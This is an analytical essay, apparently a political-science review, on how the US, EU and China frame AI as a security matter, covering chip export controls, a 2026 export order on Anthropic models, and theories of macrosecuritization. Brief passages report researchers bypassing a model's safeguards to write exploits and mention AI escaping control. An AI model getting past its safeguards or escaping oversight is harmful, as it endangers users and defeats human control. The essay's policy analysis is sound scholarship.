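Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts published by the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window along the texts and counted how often two words appeared in it together. They measured the association between the words as log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] divided by −log₂P(x, y), where P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows containing each word and P(x, y) is the share containing both. The result is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they never appear apart.

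| | Words most closely associated with "safety" | Strength | Occurrences of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health; security | 0.52; 0.32 | 154 |
| United States | Robustness; reliability | 0.38; 0.34 | 26 |
| China (*anquan*, which also means security) | Stability; evaluation | 0.24; 0.23 | 196 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word to mean different things. In their reading, European officials treat AI as a product to certify, like a medical device, American officials treat it as a system that should work reliably, and Chinese officials treat it as national infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

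The American result is very fragile. The word "robustness" appears in only 15 windows. Each use of a word falls in 15 consecutive windows, so "robustness" must have been used only once, and the same is true of "reliability". The finding about how Americans understand safety may therefore rest on one sentence. The Chinese result rests on at least nine uses of "stability", and the European one on far more text. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts show how officials mean to govern, which may differ from what they enforce.

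The paper starts from the premise that all three governments have securitized AI, but it mostly describes routine administration: conformity assessments in Europe, sector-by-sector regulation in the United States, and testing and registration in China. That looks much more like treating AI as a risk than as an emergency. The paper also argues that coordination across borders is extremely difficult because the three governments mean different things by "safe". This would be a real obstacle to a treaty that required "safe" models, because the parties would have to agree on a test. It is less of an obstacle to bargaining in general, where it often helps if the two sides want different things.

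### Security talk in Beijing

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government has been securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power, and tension with other great powers make this easier. Zeng thinks the strategy helps convince people at home but could damage the AI industry it is supposed to promote, by making it inward-looking and nationalistic.

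Zeng's later paper, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), describes how the chatbot aroused fears in China that the country was falling behind and that the technology threatened the official ideology and the regime. The government responded by regulating AI that generates text and images while trying to catch up in building it. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed Americans. Of these fears, the one for the regime comes closest to a claim of survival, though it concerns the survival of the Party's rule rather than of China as a state.

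Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Chinese Communist Party leaders present AI as a contest for national survival. The statements he quotes are milder. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI was a strategic technology with "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for mastery of high-end chips and basic software. China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. These statements concern rivalry and self-reliance, and a country can survive without its own high-end chips.

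### What the public fears

Polls suggest that Americans fear AI more than they fear losing a race to build it. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If Americans mainly feared China getting ahead, they would presumably want faster development.

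*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The public may therefore have accepted that survival is at stake, but the concern is that the technology itself endangers humanity. These figures do not support Abiri's description of "a public primed to see competition everywhere".

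The polls can be read in several ways. People who say they are somewhat concerned may be only mildly worried, and people can want AI to slow down because of jobs, electricity bills or a nearby data center. Someone can also fear both AI and China, and want the United States to slow down only if China does too. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous.

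The audiences with the power to authorize an export ban or strike down a state law are members of Congress and state legislatures, judges, allied governments and a fairly small number of officials, not these respondents. Those audiences have often rejected the China argument, or accepted it and drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### The China argument against regulation

Samm Sacks, a fellow at New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Technology companies have tried this. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

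The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The China argument may have contributed to the veto, but so may the many other arguments companies made to him, and a governor's veto after a public campaign is ordinary politics.

When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, the companies used the argument again. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". By Transformer's count, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, in support of every policy it proposed, including faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri quotes similar passages from other companies. Google wanted federal law to override state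 laws on the most advanced models, so that a single national framework could protect security and let American AI thrive. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment and warned that developers might have to move abroad if they couldn't get enough electricity. But it also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

Companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter controls on chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". When the same argument supports both a ban and its repeal, officials still have to choose between them on other grounds, and lobbyists can still influence the choice. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates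 friendly to AI and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Transformer has an interest here too. Its main funder is a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, which gives Transformer some sympathy for the laws these companies opposed. But the advertisements and submissions it describes are public.

Abiri calls the companies' position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI will last, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. He rejects all three. He argues that leads disappear within months and that good rules can attract investment by making liability predictable. He expects a lack of rules to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually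 AI that nobody can control. Since every country can talk itself into deregulating, he argues, all of them end up less safe.

Chinese companies have followed American ones closely, which supports his first point well. The second is weaker, since much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. His remark that such rules "created Tesla and BYD" also overstates their role. A badly designed safety law could still slow companies down, but his main point requires only that the danger regulation prevents is larger than the advantage a country gains by doing without it.

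According to Abiri, talk of security turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival, so that deregulation becomes the only patriotic option. If so, deregulation might count as an exceptional measure. Securitization theorists usually think of such measures as governments taking on extra powers, but suspending protections that people would otherwise insist on also fits the definition, though only if it happens outside the usual procedures.

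AI has mostly stayed within ordinary politics so far. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, as any president may do with a predecessor's order. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 members of both parties published draft legislation that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Supporters of deregulation were still seeking votes and arguing in court, which is ordinary policymaking even when they justify it on security grounds. It would be exceptional if a president used emergency powers to exempt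 AI companies from laws that Congress had refused to repeal.

### Eighteen days in June

Government control over new AI models has moved much further from ordinary politics. The change began with a domestic security problem. After Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how good its Mythos model was at hacking, the White House drafted an executive order that would give the government early access to such models. Officials invited technology executives to an Oval Office signing but canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and others. Lawfare reports that the loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China.

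Trump signed a softer version twelve days later, on June 2. The original draft would have given the government access for 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, tests a model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. If it designates the model, the developer is expected to give the government access for 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The order doesn't define "trusted partners" or set a date by which the public must get the model.

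All of this is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could hardly have created such a requirement anyway without a law from Congress.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic replied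 that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The department often sends companies private letters like this one, telling them that they now need a license for certain exports, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere. Lawfare adds that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

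The department probably did not have the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company "exports" technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it releases the technology to that person. A chatbot user receives answers but never sees the model itself. The department could argue that foreigners can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, but its own rules do not treat potential access as a release. A company challenged the order in court on June 23.

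Members of Congress also objected to the export order. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, they questioned what it meant for American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that customers might turn to Chinese models as a backup, especially ones they could download and run themselves. Critics of the export order were now using the same argument about competitiveness that had weakened the executive order.

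On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. So the government ended an exceptional measure through ordinary bargaining.

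The three checks give a mixed result. The rules clearly changed, but the government gave no public reasons for the order, and nobody in authority had to persuade an audience that survival was at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had expected that officials would probably need to securitize AI before they could register and control all the most capable systems. In June 2026 officials took a large step toward such control with a private letter. This fits the sociological version of the theory better than the founders' version, because the change came through practices and policy tools instead of speeches.

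On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got permission for a broad launch on July 8. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that consistently criticizes Trump, calls the result licensing in all but name. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and objects mainly that he can do so in secret and without a law. Two companies in one summer are weak evidence of a permanent system, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight will probably hesitate to ignore the framework, even though it is voluntary.

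Companies and officials still bargain over who gets a new model and when, but they do so in private, and Congress and the public see little of the terms. Just Security points out that this may suit the largest companies, since they help write rules that smaller competitors never see.

### Chips for China

American controls on chips are the most obvious candidate for an AI policy that is no longer open to bargaining with China. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer reports that Biden officials acted partly out of concern that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That concern comes close to treating leadership in AI as a matter of survival. But two administrations have tightened and loosened the controls several times, and controls outside ordinary politics should be hard to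 loosen.

| Date | Change in American policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule adds limits on chip exports by country and controls on the files that make up a trained model | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department announces the rule's repeal | Looser |
| January 2026 | The government approves limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Looser |
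| November 2026 | New controls on renting out chips abroad, and on chip sales to five more countries | Tighter |

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, one of its more powerful AI chips, though no longer its best. He said the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. A government that believed these chips could decide the nation's survival would be unlikely to allow their sale in exchange for a share of the proceeds. The US still blocked sales of more advanced designs as of November 2026, so the H200 was the best chip China could buy under license.

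The latest controls deal with Chinese companies that could not import the best chips and instead rented them in data centers elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, in force since November 19. Companies need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

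Politicians had been fighting over China's access to American AI for some time. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House had already passed a bill to control remote access, and that senators wanted to let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. A few days before the administration's rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

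Officials also quarreled in public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A few days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, played down his differences with Lutnick over chips, though he had earlier voiced them himself. These disputes are a strong example of Goddard and Krebs's point that people engage in politics over security policy.

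Experts also disagree about whether the controls should be negotiable. According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for an agreement on AI safety, and should not treat them as "something we could never compromise on". His colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wants to pair safety talks with tighter controls, because he thinks China will use the talks to extract concessions and close the gap.

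Even with these quarrels, chip policy faces fewer checks than most other policy because Congress has exempted export controls from many of the procedures that other regulators must follow. The government can impose controls quickly, and companies have few ways to fight them in court. It is fairly normal for an export control to take effect before the public can comment, which would look like an emergency measure in environmental policy. The exemption is a lasting part of the law, and officials now use it routinely.

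### Copying through the front door

Controls on chips do not stop Chinese companies from using distillation to copy American models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

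*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) describes a disagreement between the American and Chinese governments over distillation. One American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

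When intelligence agencies take over what might have been a dispute about terms of service, it becomes more of a security matter. But the accusation did not itself ban anything, and the two governments were at least discussing distillation. The accusation could have larger consequences inside the United States. The Commerce Department's best legal defense of its June order is that foreigners with access to a model can copy it, so the more seriously judges take distillation, the more power the government may gain over American models.

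### Rules and self-reliance in China

In China it is harder to tell an exceptional measure from an ordinary one, because the Party already censors the media and directs banks and companies. It helps to compare its AI measures with how it handled similar technologies before. In July 2023 the government issued rules for AI services that generate text and images. Companies must register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The government had long subjected online services to political censorship, so the content rules extended normal practice.

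The Chinese government had also softened the rules from its first draft. According to Abiri, it dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that all AI output be accurate. He sees this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but it could equally be ordinary economic policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares the phases of Chinese AI policy with economic indicators and calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 a "Go-Go Era" of rapid, state-led development, when leaders hoped AI would help close the technological gap with the United States.

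In China, the case for securitization is strongest for chips. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes how the central government at first left much of AI policy to provinces and cities, which cared more about AI's economic potential than about national security. Beijing wanted the country to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the share at around 30%. Since 2022 Beijing has taken much tighter control, and in July 2025 Xi publicly criticized local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries. His criticism suggests that those officials had not fully accepted the security argument that Zeng describes.

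American export controls helped bring this about. According to Bartley, decentralized development worked while China could buy what it needed abroad, and central planners stepped in when it no longer could. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He has reasons to play down Chinese demand, but if he is right, the American government has put a price on chips that China no longer much wants.

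### What is still open to bargaining

| Question | Survival claimed? | Accepted by those who decide? | Rules changed? | Still open to bargaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws in the United States | Rarely; mostly competitiveness | No, in the Senate vote of 2025 | Not through emergency powers | Yes, in public |
| Release of the most capable American models | Not in public | Officials needed little outside consent | Yes | Yes, but mostly in secret |
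| H200 chips for China | Not for this chip | Officials approved sales | Yes, towards trade | Yes |
| The most advanced chips for China | Sometimes, by officials and experts | Broadly, in Congress | Yes, through existing law | Hardly at present |
| Distillation | No | Security agencies see a threat | Not yet | Yes |
| Chinese rules on AI content | For the Party's rule more than the nation | Hard to observe | Partly | Yes on burdens, probably not on political control |
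| China's self-reliance in chips | National security, short of survival | Only partly, by local governments | Yes, central control since 2022 | Details, perhaps; the goal seems fixed |

The most advanced chips are the hardest case to classify. Both administrations have refused to allow their sale to China, and Congress has mostly pressed for stricter controls, so the issue appears to be beyond bargaining. But officials defend the policy as a way to keep an edge, and the limit on what can be sold has already been loosened once, to allow the H200. A firm refusal may also be a negotiating position. A serious Chinese offer, such as inspections of its largest data centers in exchange for better chips, would test this. If American officials refused even to discuss it, the issue would have left bargaining.

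In China, self-reliance in chips is probably the goal that has moved furthest from ordinary politics. After four years of changing rules, an American promise to keep selling chips would not reassure Beijing much, so the drive for self-reliance reflects a commitment problem as much as securitization. Beijing can still bargain over how many foreign chips its companies buy in the meantime, but such a deal becomes less valuable to both sides as Chinese chips improve.

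## Whose survival: the nation or humanity

American officials restrict chip sales and Chinese officials pursue self-reliance, each to protect their own country. But some Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were concerned about the survival of humanity. If AI endangers everyone, a policy that keeps one country ahead of the other may not reduce the danger, and may increase it.

### Something larger than a state

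The founders of securitization theory concentrated on states and similar groups. Two of them, Buzan and Wæver (2009), later explained in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that such groups can easily portray each other as threats, while anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A president who thinks the nation is in danger can ask a legislature for money and powers, but humanity as a whole has no legislature to ask.

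They proposed the idea of macrosecuritization to describe securitization above the level of the state, as in the Cold War. Governments on each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and many regional quarrels became part of the larger struggle, which sometimes kept them in check. So a securitization can extend well beyond a single state and still have an enemy. Aschenbrenner's "free world" is a referent object of this kind.

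The remedy therefore depends on both who needs protecting and where the danger comes from. All the combinations below appear in arguments about AI.

| Who is in danger | From what | Remedy | Room for a deal with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nation | A rival state | Supremacy over the rival | Narrow |
| A civilization, such as the free world | A rival bloc | An alliance strong enough to dominate | Narrow, though wide among allies |
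| Humanity | The technology | Mutual restraint | Wide, if both governments believe in the danger |
| Humanity | Anyone who might misuse the technology | Policing by the strongest states | Wide among the strongest states, narrow for everyone else |
| The nation | The technology | Restraint at home, in return for restraint abroad | Wide, if both governments believe in the danger |

In *Existential security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears outlined what a security policy for humanity might contain. It would rely mainly on mutual restraint and resilience to protect humankind, over many generations, from dangers people have created. Sears thought the usual methods of national security, such as military force and the balance of power, could make these dangers worse. A country can answer a rival's army by building a bigger one, but building more of a weapon that threatens everyone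 adds to the threat.

### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears then asked why governments so rarely follow such a policy. He answered in a doctoral dissertation on what he called macrosecuritization failure. According to Lecavalier (2023), he defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022. He died five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

Sears defines a macrosecuritization as failed when states do not respond to a warning in a way that is "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". The warning must come from someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue, present the issue as an existential threat to humanity, and offer hope of survival through extraordinary action. Since no world government can speak or act for humanity, the great powers, which are both the main speakers and the main audience, decide the outcome.

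Great powers may see the technology as a threat to humanity, which means everyone must hold back, or see a rival as a threat to the nation, which means the nation must get ahead. Sears found that the great powers can reach a consensus when the first view prevails, but that when the second does, they put their own power first because they fear each other more than they fear the technology. He named three factors that influence which view prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the government and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat.

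Sears examined ten cases, three of them at length: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The last column of the table is a separate, rather rough estimate of how much the great powers would have given up by showing restraint.

| Case | Sears's verdict | What restraint asked of the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | To give up the bomb, or the hope of having one |
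| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | Little, since they kept their own |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | Little, for states with nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | Part of their very large arsenals |
| Ozone hole | At least partial success | Some industrial chemicals |
| Global warming | Failure | Cheap fossil fuels |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Their entire nuclear deterrent |
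| Artificial intelligence | Failure | A possible military and economic lead |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Cheap fossil fuels, and quickly |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Land, farming and fishing |

Sears reached his conclusion about AI early. He defended his dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government had mentioned human extinction and AI in the same speech.

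### The bomb and the ozone layer

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes this line at the start of *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic facilities and inspect the rest. No country would be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

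This was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity by an official of the most powerful country, and it failed. The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began. It abstained when the commission voted in December, which left the plan with no chance. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work, treats the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale. In a summary of the article, its author writes that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. The author adds that people disagree about how dangerous a technology is when it is new, and by the time they agree, so many institutions depend on it that it is very hard to remove.

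A commitment problem could explain the failure without reference to stories about survival. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before it knew whether inspections worked. Even two governments that sincerely wanted to save humanity might have refused to go first.

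Efforts to protect the ozone layer went much better. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, both superpowers signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

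This may not have been a securitization at all. Diplomats bargained over the ozone treaty as they would over tariffs. They let the Soviet Union finish factories already under construction and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to help those countries pay for substitutes. No government needed emergency powers. By the founders' demanding test, the issue never left ordinary bargaining, and the precaution looks like Corry's grammar of risk. If so, the treaty's success for humanity is weak evidence for macrosecuritization.

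The two cases also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of leaders' framing. A country could threaten its neighbors if it secretly kept nuclear weapons, but would gain only cheaper refrigeration if it secretly kept making CFCs. Companies could also develop substitutes for CFCs and sell them at a profit.

### What ten cases can prove

The same problem affects all ten cases. The four successes required the great powers to give up fairly little, and the six failures would have required them to give up a lot. The size of the sacrifice therefore sorts the cases exactly as Sears's theory does, and we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Both may be partly right, since leaders probably find it easier to talk about humanity when they have little to give up. If so, talk of national survival would be more a symptom of the obstacle than its cause.

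Sears counts a case as a macrosecuritization failure only if states respond inadequately, so it is true by definition that such a failure leaves the danger in place. The claim that the national story causes the inadequate response needs evidence, and testing it would require measuring the story's strength independently of the outcome.

In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) raises doubts about individual cases, asking whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons program ever. He also suggests that anti-ballistic missile control, which isn't among the ten cases, was an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Adding it would help because what states gave up and how they described the threat match less closely there. Each superpower gave up most of a possible defense while it still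 regarded the other as a mortal danger.

Some political scientists explain the failures without pointing to an enemy. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied nuclear weapons and climate change and concluded that policy makers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" existential threats, which may mean that leaders come to treat them as permanent conditions. Public surveys fit that reading. According to the lock-in article, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about.

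The Quinnipiac poll needs careful interpretation because people can accept that a technology threatens human survival and still not ask their government to do anything unusual about it.

The ten cases show that great powers can agree on a particular danger while remaining rivals in general. The superpowers negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer during the Cold War. The cases are of little help in estimating how likely such agreement is for AI.

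### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, in which the free world has to reach superintelligence before China does. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three referred to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly referred to the risk that AGI poses to humanity. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner was telling the same story Sears associated with failure.

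The counts are a fair guide to emphasis. Futerman's more interesting claim is that the essay helps create the danger it describes. Aschenbrenner presents a government AGI project as a forecast. But if AGI is so expensive that only a government can pay for it, officials will fund it only once they believe the nation's survival depends on it. Persuading them of this makes the project more likely. If nobody does, AGI may arrive later, and governments would lose little by giving it up, because they would only be declining to spend a fortune on something dangerous.

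Futerman also doubts that the leader would stop to make AI safe. A government that had raced because it believed survival was at stake would have to drop that belief just when the race seemed nearly won. He points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed. The scientists who wanted international control after the war, including some who had helped start the project, had by then lost much of their influence to the national security establishment.

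Futerman argues that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner thinks, a country that saw its rival about to build superintelligence would have a reason to strike first. Both countries could avoid this by agreeing not to build it. They would be better placed than the negotiators of 1946, because neither has a superintelligence to give up. Futerman does not say that such an agreement would be easy, and he mainly objects that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause without arguing against it.

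The best defense of Aschenbrenner is that governments respond to incentives, which a better story doesn't change. Officials who take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also understand the value of being first. They would be just as tempted to break a treaty whether its preamble mentioned the nation or humanity. Aschenbrenner also cares about more than the nation. He wants a lead to allow time to make superintelligence safe, and he writes that he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. On this reading, the nation is the means and humanity is the end, so counting words is a poor way to judge his aims.

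This reply is strong if a lead of a few months is decisive and cheating is hard to detect. Those are questions about the technology and about inspections, which a theory of rhetoric can't answer. The reply is weaker if racing carries a large risk of ruin, because then the incentives themselves favor restraint, and officials who talk about humanity are describing their situation correctly.

There is little evidence so far that Aschenbrenner's essay brought about the world it predicted. Officials convinced by it would hardly have approved the sale of H200 chips to China. In November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Futerman's worry about what happens late in a race is more serious but remains untested.

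### Who speaks for humanity?

Even if the humanity story won, it might still be a dangerous way to govern. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a powerful group can present its own interests as those of the species. Someone has to decide what threatens humanity and how to respond. Hobson and Corry fear that protecting humanity would become the work of "a global security elite" acting within the existing international hierarchy.

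They make three more specific objections to Sears. The first is that treating humanity as a single thing to be saved hides how unequally people create extreme risks and suffer from them. Sears had come to share some of this concern. In a reflection that Belfield quotes, he admitted that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference".

Hobson and Corry also object to confusing threats with risks. If governments use emergency powers against everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible, they have no obvious place to stop. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their view leads to surveillance of the whole planet. Finally, they argue that the modern idea of security developed alongside sovereign states, especially in the United States from about 1940, and may not work the same way without a sovereign state. Declaring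 the planet a security matter could bring in the idea of a world state without anyone having argued for it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the objection some force. It has probably made everyone safer, but five countries kept their bombs while the others promised not to build any. An AI agreement could easily be as unequal. A ban on very large training runs might leave the United States and China in charge of the most capable systems and of the inspections, and a country such as India or Brazil could reasonably object that nobody had appointed them. This is a reason to be careful about who writes and enforces the rules, but it doesn't count against two rivals limiting themselves, which imposes nothing on anyone else.

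Kivimäki (2025), in *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, would avoid the language of security altogether. He argues that one country can have security by itself, but peace exists only between countries. Officials who frame a threat as a security matter look at the enemy's character and try to change its behavior through power. If they frame it as a matter of peace, they look at the relationship, including what they themselves do to provoke the other side, and turn to dialogue, restraint and compromise. Kivimäki calls this second approach "peacification".

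Kivimäki compared the published papers of American presidents from 1993 to 2014 with the number of deaths in organized violence. More security framing was associated with more deaths, while more peace framing and a higher ratio of peace to security framing were associated with fewer. Kivimäki stresses that these are only correlations. The causation could easily run the other way, since presidents presumably talk more about security when a war is going badly. He also accepts that some enemies may be impossible to negotiate with.

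Peacification addresses only half of the AI problem. It suits the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, where each government could ask how its own controls and declarations look to the other. Kivimäki excludes threats that nobody intends, because "we cannot have peace with the environment", and this seems to exclude an AI system that escaped control by accident. A system that pursued its own goals is harder to classify, but diplomats have no experience of improving relations with an AI system.

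Risk management is less dramatic than any of these. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify a tension in American statements between securitizing AI for the nation and for humanity. Under risk management, governments don't have to choose between the two, because they can agree on tests, incident reports or limits without agreeing on whose survival is at stake. It also avoids much of what worries Hobson and Corry, provided officials keep to ordinary powers. But routine regulation is slow, and if AI research accelerates as much as some researchers expect, there may be too little time for it.

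### One sentence in 2023

The best-known statement on behalf of humanity is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) notes that senior researchers widely endorsed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and some prominent Chinese scientists signed it.

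The sentence presents AI as a threat to survival, but it is otherwise closer to risk framing than to a securitizing move. It names no enemy and proposes no specific measure, and "priority" is a word from ordinary budgeting. This probably helps explain why people with such different interests could sign it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much further. Its researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and it campaigns for an international halt.

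The signatories also show that one person can easily use both stories. Altman warned Washington about China before he signed, and his company did so afterwards. Amodei proposed his alliance of democracies a year and a half after signing. They may have believed everything they said, since AI could both endanger everyone and give one country power over another. But the two beliefs support competing policies.

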